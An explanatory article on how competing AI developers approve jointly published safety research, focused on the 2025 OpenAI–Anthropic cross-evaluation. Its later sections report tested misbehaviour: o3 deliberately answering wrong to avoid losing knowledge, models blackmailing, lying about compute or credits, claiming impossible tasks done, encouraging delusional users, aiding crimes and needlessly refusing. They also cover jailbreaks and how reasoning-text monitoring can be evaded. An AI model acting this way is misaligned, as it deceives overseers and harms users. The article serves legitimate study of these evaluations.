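# How safety research published jointly by rival AI developers gets approved

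## What must be approved when rival AI labs publish together

Companies that compete to build advanced AI models sometimes publish safety research jointly. They have tested each other's models, had their employees co-author papers, and given non-public material to an outside evaluator who then wrote about several of them at once. Joint work needs clearance, meaning approval to publish, from every organisation whose staff or non-public information appears in it. The companies most often involved are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory; and Meta. They have published little about how they grant approval. Some of the evidence comes from disclosures in published reports and from former employees writing under their own names. The rest comes from press reports that mostly rely on unnamed sources, so it is less reliable.

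Rival AI labs began writing safety papers together when they had few secrets to protect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described five open problems about accidents in machine learning, such as how to stop a system from earning a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by staff of OpenAI and DeepMind, showed how to train a simulated agent using human judgments. People compared pairs of short clips of the agent and chose the one closer to the desired behaviour. The researchers then fitted a reward function to those choices and trained the agent on it. The paper gave enough detail for a competitor to reproduce the method. Neither company sold a chatbot at the time, but developers later used descendants of the method to train commercial chatbots. In 2023,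 OpenAI left the architecture, training data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety.

### Review inside a single company

Publication review is a company's internal check of a paper before release. When reviewers cut or delay a draft, they usually do so because it gives away trade secrets, contains hazardous detail, exposes the company to legal claims, or harms its reputation.

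The companies seldom disclose who reviews research before publication. One exception is an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which opened with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. For papers by OpenAI's own staff, the best account comes from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote in October 2024 that the company had become so high-profile, "and its outputs reviewed from so many different angles", that he could not publish on every topic important to him. He may also have meant outside scrutiny, but his next sentence concerns publication review. Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and still thought some limits were reasonable. OpenAI did not respond to Business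 Insider's request for comment.

Reporting on publication approval at Google DeepMind mostly concerns trade secrets. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (Investing.com, April 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. Three former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release studies that could benefit competitors. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists in all, according to *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025). DeepMind defended the changes and said it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

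A month before that report, Nicholas Carlini's *Career Update* (2025) described the same trend first-hand. Carlini, who studies the security of machine-learning systems, left DeepMind for Anthropic because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He wrote that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He kept the specifics private, so his post supports the press reports in general but cannot confirm the embargo. Meta tightened its rules in the same year. Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab would need an additional review before publishing. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* puts the number of sources at six and adds that some employees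 saw the change as a limit on their scientific freedom.

Hazardous detail means information that would help someone do harm, such as a working attack on a model's defences. Some developers also count faster progress in AI as a hazard. An Anthropic employee has explained that the company regards no area of research as safe to publish by default, weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating AI capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal review. The employee declined to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe to publish, saying that doing so would be irresponsible. A method that would speed up the whole field would also help competitors, so when a company withholds one, outsiders cannot tell whether safety or competition decided the matter.

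Lawyers look for breaches of contract, statements that could create liability and, where competitors cooperate, breaches of competition law. They can influence a paper's wording as well as its contents. Carlini wanted scientific papers free of "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". Between organisations, confidentiality agreements are the main legal control. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement. It acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, but reports that it changed no conclusion at OpenAI's request.

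Protecting their reputation is the reason companies are least likely to admit to when they block a paper, and most of the evidence for it is second-hand. Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a report by the magazine WIRED that OpenAI had grown "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, wrote in a farewell message of a tension between rigorous research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing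 Research*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). The OpenAI staff's allegations concern economic research, and it is not known whether the company's reviewers treat safety papers the same way.

Employment contracts can protect an employer's reputation even after a researcher leaves. In autumn 2026, DeepMind staff in London protested against clauses that forbid them to criticise Google for life, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, which draws on The Washington Post. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, an executive told staff on 30 October that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and a spokesperson said on 3 November that new contracts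 no longer extend it beyond employment. Existing contracts did not change. British law already voids such a clause to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, the legal term for whistleblowing in the public interest. But an ordinary research paper that finds fault with a Google model may not qualify, in which case a former DeepMind employee who co-writes one at a rival would have only Google's assurance to rely on.

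### Safety findings that are also trade secrets

According to Carlini, Anthropic treats safety work as research and publishes it because its people believe safety should not be a competitive advantage. They do not count training the best models as research, so that work stays unpublished. Carlini conceded that he had received special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances. Safety work is hard to separate from training work when a safety result makes sense only to someone who knows how the developer trained the model.

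An evaluator cannot tell readers how much to believe some findings about a model's reasoning text without disclosing part of the developer's training method. Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, and some developers hide it from customers. Suppose an evaluator reads this text and finds no sign that the model plans to deceive anyone. The finding is real evidence if the developer left the reasoning alone during training, but it is worth little if the developer penalised suspicious reasoning, because the model may have learned to keep its plans out of the text.

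When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the raw reasoning text, and METR detected cheating on its software tasks at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR still found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, since more dangerous tendencies would probably have been visible too. It partly credited OpenAI's "refraining from training against the chain of thought" for this openness. Any competitor who read METR's post learned something about how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI's reviewers allowed the line, unsurprisingly, since the choice reflects well on the company. If OpenAI had penalised the reasoning during training, disclosing that would have revealed just as much about its methods but brought it no credit.

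Excerpts from a model's reasoning raise a further difficulty. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning text helped to establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Long extracts would let readers check that judgement, but they would also give competitors material for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Lucas Sato of METR listed some longer reasoning extracts among the material redacted, or removed before publication, from its GPT-5 report, along with details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. Sato said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions, but readers have to take that on trust. Companies also redact their own documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on publishing and redacting its risk reports.

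The overlap extends to model design. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR called the model a low-risk step partly because OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to architectures or training incentives. Outsiders cannot check that judgement without the details of both. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* mentions a 2026 press report about new OpenAI architectures with lower monitorability, meaning their reasoning text makes it harder for an observer to detect what the model intends to do. Both the public and competitors have an interest in knowing about such a change. A person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

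### Four forms of joint work

When two companies publish together, each brings its own review, and the form of the publication decides how far one company's objection reaches.

When rival labs write a single text together, each company's approval covers every sentence. Each company can withhold approval until the authors change a passage, or refuse altogether. The remaining authors may then publish without the objecting company's researchers if they use none of its confidential information, but they no longer have a joint paper. Authors can make many of the cuts before a shared draft exists. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had removed sensitive details from materials for cross-company work before sharing them, according to the researchers' open letter, as reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety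 researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

In a parallel release, each party publishes its own report at the same time as the other. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 for a cross-evaluation, in which each company ran its own tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is Anthropic's report. The companies exchanged results before publishing to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings, which gave each an opportunity to object. A company without a contractual right of approval cannot remove a sentence from its rival's report, but it can keep findings out of the report by limiting what the rival can test. For this exercise, both companies relaxed some model-external safeguards, which are filters placed around a model rather than behaviour trained into it. Anthropic's team still could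 not use tests that rely on private reasoning text.

An industry body can also publish in its own name. The main example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Each member controls what its staff contribute and what information it shares. Whether one member's objection can stop the whole report depends on the body's internal rules. Because the report carries the body's name, readers usually cannot tell who objected or to what.

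In the remaining form, an outsider with access to several companies writes the report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied access to internal models and non-public information about how they use and monitor them. None of the four had the right to approve the public report. Each could redact or anonymise facts about itself, but had no say over METR's conclusions about the industry or over the facts of the other three. Each could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether some other company began the process and withdrew.

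### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical case, Labs A and B have tested each other's models and have the same five findings. Each lab marks each finding as publishable or not.

| Finding | Lab A | Lab B | Co-written text | Parallel release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both models flatter users | Yes | Yes | Appears | In both reports |
| 2. A's model assists with crimes once its outer filters are off | No (reputation) | Yes | Cut | In B's report only |
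| 3. B's model keeps its plans out of its reasoning text because B penalised such text in training | Yes | No (trade secret) | Cut | In A's report only |
| 4. One prompt defeats the refusals of both models | No (hazard) | No (hazard) | Cut | Cut |
| 5. Both models behave worse in long conversations | Yes | Yes | Appears | In both reports |

Both labs must approve each finding in a co-written text, so only findings 1 and 5 are published. In a parallel release, each finding needs only one lab's approval, and four of the five are published. The two co-written findings are also the mildest. They apply equally to both models, so someone who read only that text would not learn that either lab had a problem of its own. Readers of the parallel reports need both, because A omits the finding that embarrasses it and B omits the one that exposes its training method.

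The advantage of parallel release shrinks if A learned about the training penalty from B in confidence. A then needs B's consent to mention the penalty even in its own report, and the total falls to three. A could still publish its observation that the reasoning text of B's model rarely mentions plans, without giving the cause. In one respect this would be worse than publishing nothing, because readers might take the lack of plans in the text as a sign of good behaviour.

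The count also assumes that labs are willing to publish each other's faults. According to Sherwood News, DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models as well as in Google's. A lab that expects its rival to retaliate has a reason to withhold such findings, and if both A and B reasoned this way, findings 2 and 3 would be missing from the parallel reports too.

If two labs each approve any given finding with probability p and decide independently, the finding appears in a co-written text with probability p² and in at least one of two parallel reports with probability 1 − (1 − p)². For p = 0.6, these probabilities are 36% and 84%. With four labs writing one text, the probability is p⁴, so labs that each approve 80% of findings would jointly publish only about 41%. Real decisions are not independent because companies share many worries, especially about hazardous detail, and this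 narrows the gap between joint and parallel publication.

One advantage of co-written findings is that the company whose model has the fault has already agreed to them. When lab A alone publishes a fault in lab B's model, B can dispute the method or say that A misused the model. B would find it awkward to contest the fault after clearing a joint text that describes it.

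## The 2025 OpenAI–Anthropic exercise: access terms and release

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developer intends. They ran the tests in June and early July and released their reports in parallel on 27 August. Bowman and colleagues wrote Anthropic's report. OpenAI published its own under nearly the same title, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise: OpenAI Safety Tests* (2025).

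| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Access | OpenAI's public API, some filters relaxed | Anthropic's public API, some filters relaxed |
| Behaviour tested | Flattery, help with crimes, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Ignoring the developer's instructions, yielding to jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming |
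| Byline | Eight named researchers | OpenAI |

Anthropic's team picked the four OpenAI models as a representative sample of those most widely used. Each lab also ran its tests on its own models for comparison, so both reports cover all six models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI used "scheming" for several kinds of deception, such as lying about a finished task or underperforming on purpose.

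GPT-5 was not included because the exercise covered only models that customers could already use, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, about a month after testing ended. Other outsiders evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gives such evaluators early versions of its models, and gives several organisations direct access to reasoning text. Those evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and need OpenAI's approval to publish. Anthropic's team had much shallower access, and it is unclear whether it also needed approval to publish.

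About seven weeks passed between the end of testing and the release, and neither company has explained how it used them. Analysis, the exchange of results and each company's publication review would all have taken time. The delay also made the findings less damaging, whether or not anyone intended that, because by the release date both companies had newer models and pointed to them in answering criticism of the older ones. Anthropic had updated its top model to Claude Opus 4.1 in early August, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*, a Bloomberg story published in Deccan Chronicle.

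The release went ahead even though relations between the two companies had worsened in the meantime. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

### What each lab could use

Each lab accessed the other's models through its public API, the interface outside developers use to send requests to a model. An API leaves out the extra instructions and filters that a finished product may add, so Bowman and colleagues warned that many of their findings would not carry over to ChatGPT.

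The companies had less to clear for release because the exercise was limited to public models. OpenAI's contracts with outside evaluators, excerpted in its post on external testing, treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. One excerpt lifts confidentiality from non-commercial research results if the model is already on general release. OpenAI has not said whether its agreement with Anthropic used similar language, but the same reasoning would apply, since a paying customer could have discovered much of what the testers found and neither company could easily call it a secret.

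Each company gave the other access with relaxed safeguards, which an ordinary customer could not have got. If a filter blocks a request for bomb-making instructions, the tester cannot see how the model itself would have responded. Neither company disclosed which filters it relaxed or by how much, so readers cannot tell whether the two made equal concessions.

Each lab used its own existing tests with as little change as possible. The labs therefore did not have to negotiate a shared set, and as far as either company has disclosed, neither had a say in the questions its models would face. Using existing tests also narrowed the exercise for technical reasons. Anthropic left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it was incompatible with the type of API that Anthropic's tools handled best. OpenAI dropped its tests of developer messages, a separate channel for instructions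 that its models have but Claude lacks.

A lab that runs private tests through a rival's API also takes a risk, because the rival could keep the prompts and train its next model to pass the tests. The two reports contain no terms on storing such data. OpenAI does offer some outside evaluators an arrangement in which it keeps none of their data. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the two companies were negotiating a binding cross-testing agreement in 2026 that would stop each from keeping the other's data.

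Only OpenAI's testers could make use of their rival's reasoning text. They usually ran Claude with reasoning switched on, and OpenAI's report includes excerpts of Claude Opus 4's reasoning. OpenAI also published a few excerpts that it had chosen from o3's reasoning, which Anthropic's testers could not examine in bulk. In one of them, o3 decides to claim that it has finished an impossible task.

### The exchange of results before release

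Only Anthropic disclosed the exchange of results. Bowman and colleagues hoped the exchange would prevent misunderstandings "in the use of either company's models". Read literally, this covers mistakes in operating an unfamiliar model, such as one described in their own report. They tested OpenAI's models with software built for Claude, in which a model requests a tool by writing plain text into the conversation, whereas OpenAI's API has a dedicated channel for such requests. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, and Anthropic's team attributed these almost entirely to its own set-up. OpenAI's staff could have spotted the problem in the results, though Anthropic's team may well have noticed it unaided.

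To correct mistakes of this kind, a company needs only a right to comment, which lets it read the results or a draft and point out errors while the other side decides what to do about them. A right to block is much stronger, because the other side cannot publish without the company's consent. For the tool errors, a right to comment would have let OpenAI explain its API and ask for a new run, but Anthropic could still have published the old one. With a right to block, OpenAI could have insisted on the new run or had the result removed.

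Both companies have claimed the right to approve some outside evaluators' reports. Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts show that evaluators must submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publication. Anthropic told Reuters in October 2026 that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Neither company has disclosed whether it could demand changes to the other's report in the 2025 exercise.

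OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their agreement. In OpenAI's contract excerpts, the contract's own terms count as confidential. If the two companies signed something similar, each might need the other's permission to publish it.

The two reports give some clues to how much each company saw of the other's work. OpenAI's report has a section on what the company learned from Anthropic's tests, which mentions even minor categories such as "Spirituality & Gratitude", so OpenAI's staff must have studied Anthropic's results before release day. The reports also share some wording. Both describe relaxing safeguards "that would otherwise interfere with the completion of the" tests ("evaluations" in Anthropic's report), and both disclaim precise comparisons between the companies' models for much the same reasons. Perhaps one team had read the other's draft, or the two had agreed on some of the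 language. Either would mean that the companies exchanged more than results, but would not show that one could force a change on the other.

Each company published findings embarrassing to the other, so if either had a broad veto, it did not use it to block all such material. Anthropic's team reported that the models it studied had helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks, and singled out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as especially permissive. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy.

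The timing was also awkward for OpenAI. Earlier that week, a lawsuit against the company had alleged that a teenager died by suicide after using its chatbot as a coach, Deccan Chronicle reported. Anthropic's report included a conversation in which GPT-4.1 encouraged a simulated user who was withdrawing from an antipsychotic drug and showed signs of delusion. OpenAI's lawyers would have had good reason to want that passage removed. It stayed in, which suggests they could not remove it or chose not to, though they may have had other passages removed.

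### Who arranged it and who signed off

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic thanked four people for facilitating the exercise. Three worked at OpenAI: D. Sculley, Kai Y. Xiao and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company. The fourth was Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Bowman's team did not say what the four did, so Hobbhahn may have done anything from making introductions to helping with the terms.

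Apollo had worked closely with OpenAI. It had helped design the scheming tests that OpenAI ran on Claude, and OpenAI lists Apollo's report on the o1 model among publications that OpenAI reviewed before release. Apollo therefore knew from experience how OpenAI clears outside work. In its own report, OpenAI credited Apollo with helping to design tests but did not mention Apollo having any part in arranging the exercise. OpenAI also thanked "the researchers at Anthropic" without naming them.

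Neither company described its internal sign-off. Anthropic's team also thanked Sam Marks and Stuart Ritchie for input on its post, the only visible sign that anyone besides the authors and OpenAI commented on it. Lawyers and communications staff may have read both reports without being named, since acknowledgements seldom list them. METR disclosed more about clearance in the notice at the top of its later post on GPT-5.6 Sol than either company did in 2025.

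### How each company presented the results

OpenAI's report has a corporate byline. In the first paragraph, OpenAI credits GPT-5, its newest product, with substantial improvements in sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination (making up facts) and resistance to misuse. For most of the weaknesses Anthropic found, OpenAI mentions something it had already done about them. It cites GPT-5 and a new training technique called Safe Completions for misuse, and GPT-5 and OpenAI's first public evaluations of the problem for sycophancy.

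OpenAI treated Anthropic's findings largely as support for its existing plans. Under the heading "Validation of safety & alignment research priorities", it wrote that the weak areas generally matched its own active research. It described the good results of its reasoning models as outside confirmation of its internal findings, which is a fair reading of Anthropic's results for o3. OpenAI's account of misuse is noticeably milder than Anthropic's. OpenAI related Anthropic's tests to its own efforts to reduce disallowed content "such as hate speech or illicit advice", whereas Bowman and colleagues described models helping with improvised bombs and the purchase of nuclear materials. OpenAI did link to Anthropic's report and recommended reading both.

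Some of this framing reached the press. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* summarized Anthropic's findings, then noted that Anthropic had not tested GPT-5 and that the model had a feature meant to protect users from dangerous queries. Anthropic's tests could not show that OpenAI had already dealt with the problems, but a reader could easily draw that conclusion from the article.

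Anthropic's report names its eight authors, including Nicholas Carlini, a former Google DeepMind researcher. The byline shows readers who stands behind the findings, but it does not mean that the company reviewed the text less closely. In the summary, the authors judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be aligned as well as Anthropic's own models or better. In their later tests, Claude Opus 4.1, a newer Anthropic model, showed significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy. They conceded that Anthropic's updates since the exercise had brought smaller changes than GPT-5 had.

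OpenAI and Anthropic each described the other's faults in detail but wrote only briefly about the faults the other had reported in them. In its closing reflections, Anthropic thanked OpenAI for new evidence on "alignment, robustness, and instruction following" but did not mention that Claude had so often refused to answer factual questions.

The companies also differed on how much of this work to do in future. OpenAI found the tests "overall straightforward to run" and thought more standardised tools would make "future iterations even easier". It presented testing between labs as a way to evaluate safety across the industry. Anthropic's team was pleased with the precedent and welcomed further evaluations of its own models, but expected closely coordinated exercises to remain "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio". The team wrote that such exercises take substantial logistical effort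 and often require expertise in using another company's models.

Anthropic's team saw more promise in publishing the tests themselves, which other developers and outside evaluators could then run. It was already working to release several from the exercise, including SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it. Tests are also much easier to clear for release, because a lab needs only its own approval. Other labs can then run them on any public model without negotiating a joint report, but they have to do so with the filters on unless the model's developer cooperates.

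## What the 2025 exercise left out, and the effect on its results

OpenAI and Anthropic explained most of the omissions from their 2025 exercise, and few were due to secrecy. The table sorts the main omissions by the reason the testers gave.

| Omission | Whose tests | Reason | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that require private reasoning text | Anthropic's | Access | Weak evidence on what OpenAI's models intended |
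| o3-pro | Anthropic's | Tooling | No results for that model |
| Reasoning carried over from one turn to the next | Anthropic's | Tooling | o3 and o4-mini probably did worse at long tasks, including harmful ones |
| Some tests with developer messages | OpenAI's | Comparability | Missing scores, some better and some worse for OpenAI's models |
| Web browsing in factual tests | OpenAI's | Difficulty | More errors and refusals than in normal use |
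| Details of weapons, drugs and cyberattacks | Anthropic's | Hazard (evident, though not stated) | Readers cannot judge how useful the models' answers were |
| Scores for deception and self-preservation | Anthropic's | Reliability | No figures to compare |

Only the missing reasoning text reflects something a company hides from its competitors.

### Anthropic's automated conversations

Most of Anthropic's evidence came from an auditing agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Bowman and colleagues gave it 250 short instructions, called seed prompts, describing situations to explore. One had the agent pose as a partner at a wealth-management firm and test whether the model would move clients into risky, high-fee investments. The agent then played the user, invented the files and tool results, and talked to the model under test. A separate Claude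 Opus 4 scored the conversations for behaviours such as flattery or cooperation with crime, usually without being told which model it was scoring. Each pooled score averages roughly 1,250 conversations, about 1,000 with 32 turns and 250 with 80.

The absolute scores mean little because they depend on what the seed prompts happened to test. Clear differences between models were more informative and generally matched what the team saw in the transcripts. When the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) encouraged misuse, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated most readily, usually after a simple request. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but often needed a more elaborate pretext, while Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. o3 also refused harmless requests most often, with about 4% of its conversations scoring high for needless refusal, compared with less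 than 1% of Sonnet 4's. In one scenario, o3 was supposed to act as a cybersecurity assistant but would not even review a requirements document.

All six models sometimes encouraged users who seemed delusional, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did so most often. They typically began by suggesting that the user seek help, then became encouraging after a few turns. All six also occasionally reported wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. In one fictional scenario, GPT-4.1 ran the water supply of a city in drought and emailed reporters that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times more water per person than the slums. The agent had prompted it to act independently and had put a list of press contacts where it would find it.

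Anthropic's team ran Claude without its optional reasoning step in these conversations and did not explain why. o3 and o4-mini reason at every turn. OpenAI's testers usually switched Claude's reasoning on, so the two companies' results for Claude Opus 4 mostly come from different configurations. The difference matters because Opus 4 did worse on OpenAI's scheming tests with reasoning on than with it off.

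### Missing scores and unsuitable tools

The auditing agent also tested for strategic deception and self-preservation, but Anthropic published no scores for either. Those scenarios involved several conflicting incentives, and the agent often failed to set them up as planned. The scoring model also lost track of the consequences of the tested model's actions. The highest-scoring conversations were convoluted rather than alarming. Anthropic's researchers read transcripts themselves and saw little of concern beyond the blackmail findings they had already published.

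Leaving out unreliable scores was reasonable and does not obviously favour either company. But it leaves readers of these automated test results with only the team's overall impression of two of the behaviours most relevant to misalignment.

The tool errors described in the previous section affected about 6% of GPT-4o's and o3's transcripts and made the same scenarios harder to interpret. If that share applies to the pool of 1,250 conversations, about 75 were affected for each model. Most often, a model said it was using a tool but ended its turn before doing so. In many cases, the model recovered after a reminder. Anthropic's team did not think the errors had substantially changed its findings on flattery or misuse. That seems plausible, since those behaviours mostly show up in what a model writes to the user.

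The software also didn't preserve o3 and o4-mini's reasoning from one turn to the next, which Anthropic described as a limitation of its own infrastructure. The effect could be considerable in long tasks. When Anthropic's team tested whether models could carry out hidden sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, and the team attributed most of the difference to the tools it had built for the test. Trouble using the tools would make a model less able to do harm, so the flaw probably made OpenAI's models look safer on this measure than they were.

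Another set of tests used a few hand-built fictional scenarios in which models could do something harmful, such as blackmail. Each test lasted a single turn, so the loss of reasoning between turns could not affect it. GPT-4.1 behaved badly about as often as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, and GPT-4o about as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. The team had to modify the scenarios for the two reasoning models, and in the modified versions o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

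Neither figure is directly comparable with the other models' results. Even the comparison between o3 and o4-mini is a less reliable guide to their overall conduct than it appears, because a model that did not blackmail anyone sometimes did something else wrong, as when o3 made up facts that served its own interests. Bowman and colleagues recommended treating the results as "existence proofs" that the models would do such things under some prompts.

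### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic's published excerpts omit the steps for preparing a biological weapon, the names of two drugs and how to make them, and the code for a cyberattack. The team gave no reason, but the hazard is obvious. It hid the name of the biological agent in the excerpt, even though its introduction to that excerpt mentions anthrax. It also removed the names of a city, a law enforcement agency and several news outlets from invented scenarios, presumably to avoid associating real organisations with fictional events.

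With the details removed, readers can see that a model answered a dangerous question but not whether the answer would have worked. The published scores do not show this either. The redacted excerpts came from a second agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, which chose its own lines of attack and investigated each model 50 times. Claude then rated the worst answers by how immediate the harm was, how specific the instructions were, how severe the consequences could be and how much easier the answers made it to do harm. Correctness was not a factor, so a confident answer could score highly even if it contained a mistake that would make it fail. Specialists could check the unredacted transcripts in private, but neither company mentioned asking any to do so.

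### OpenAI could read both sides' reasoning

An excerpt from o3's reasoning in OpenAI's report shows what Anthropic's team could have missed by testing without such text. The testers led o3 to believe that its developers would remove some of its knowledge if it scored high on a test. In its reasoning, o3 planned to get no more than half the questions right and chose some to answer "purposely wrong". Someone who saw only the answers would probably have concluded that o3 did not know the material.

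METR, an outside evaluator, had already identified this problem when testing o3. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the safety document released with the two models, reports that METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs but cautioned that it would not necessarily be detectable there. For the same reason, Anthropic's failure to find much worrying deception in o3 is weak evidence that the model is honest.

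OpenAI could also compare how openly the two companies' models reasoned about deception. It found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, which made it easier to monitor, while Claude Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying while deceiving someone. In OpenAI's example, Opus 4 had a fixed allowance of computing power and used a loophole to get more. When confronted, it planned a reply that "minimizes direct admission" of what it had done.

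This comparison favours OpenAI, and Anthropic could not check it because it could not see o3's reasoning. OpenAI chose the excerpts and gave no figure for how often each model was explicit. It also did not say whether the Claude reasoning it received through the public API was complete or summarised. A summary might have softened blunt wording.

In August 2025, OpenAI illustrated the scenario only with Opus 4, so readers who had not seen OpenAI's April system card could think the behaviour was peculiar to Claude. The card described Apollo Research's tests of o3 and o4-mini, which included what appears to be the same scenario. One of OpenAI's models raised its allowance from 100 to 500 credits and then lied to an administrator about it.

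OpenAI also published unflattering material about its own model. Besides planning to deceive, o3 wrote some nearly unintelligible reasoning, such as "Use vantage illusions circumvent walkway illusions", which a competitor or critic would have found informative. OpenAI warned that all its excerpts of scheming were highly atypical because the tests were designed to stress the models.

### How the developer message changed a result

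OpenAI's tests of instruction-following show most clearly how an omission can change a score. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. For example, a business building a tutoring service would put its rules in the developer message, and its students would write user messages. Claude has no separate developer level, so OpenAI based its comparison on system messages.

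In the tutoring test, the model had to help a student with a mathematics problem without giving away the answer, while the user tried to get it to reveal the answer. The most effective attempt, a calm message from a supposed fellow tutor who wanted to evaluate the model's teaching, worked on all but one of the models. Far-fetched claims, such as that the tutor had won a "Tutor of the Month" award, failed on all of them.

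OpenAI's system card gives the scores at launch for the rule in each position. A score of 1 means the model never gave away the answer.

| Model | Rule in system message | Rule in developer message | Answers given away per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 9, falling to 1 |
| o4-mini | 0.69 | 0.93 | 31, falling to 7 |

Moving the rule eliminated about eight in nine of o3's failures and narrowed the gap between the two models from 22 points to 6. These figures predate the exercise, but OpenAI reported a similar effect that summer. With the developer message included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75.

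In the comparison with Claude, which used only the system message, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning were the two best models, and Sonnet did far better than Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. The results cannot show whether Sonnet would have done about as well as o3 if OpenAI had used o3's developer-message score.

Using only system messages made sense because it gave all the models the same kind of instruction, but it may not have reflected how customers use OpenAI's models. Anthropic's team noted that, as it understood the API, some newer OpenAI models receive a customer's system message marked as a developer message, to show that it does not come from OpenAI. If o3 was one of them, the score OpenAI left out of the comparison was closer to what a tutoring company would have experienced.

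Some of the system prompts in Anthropic's misuse tests encouraged harmful behaviour, and o3 may have given them less authority than Claude did. That could have made it easier for o3 to refuse, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tested this.

OpenAI also dropped developer messages from tests in which a model has to protect a secret, which probably helped its own models. In the launch tests, o3 protected a forbidden phrase 97% of the time when the attack came from a user and 93% when it came from a developer. For o4-mini, the figures were 94% and 85%. OpenAI published only the user version in August. The omission lowered OpenAI's scores on one test and probably raised them on another, so comparability is a more convincing explanation than self-interest.

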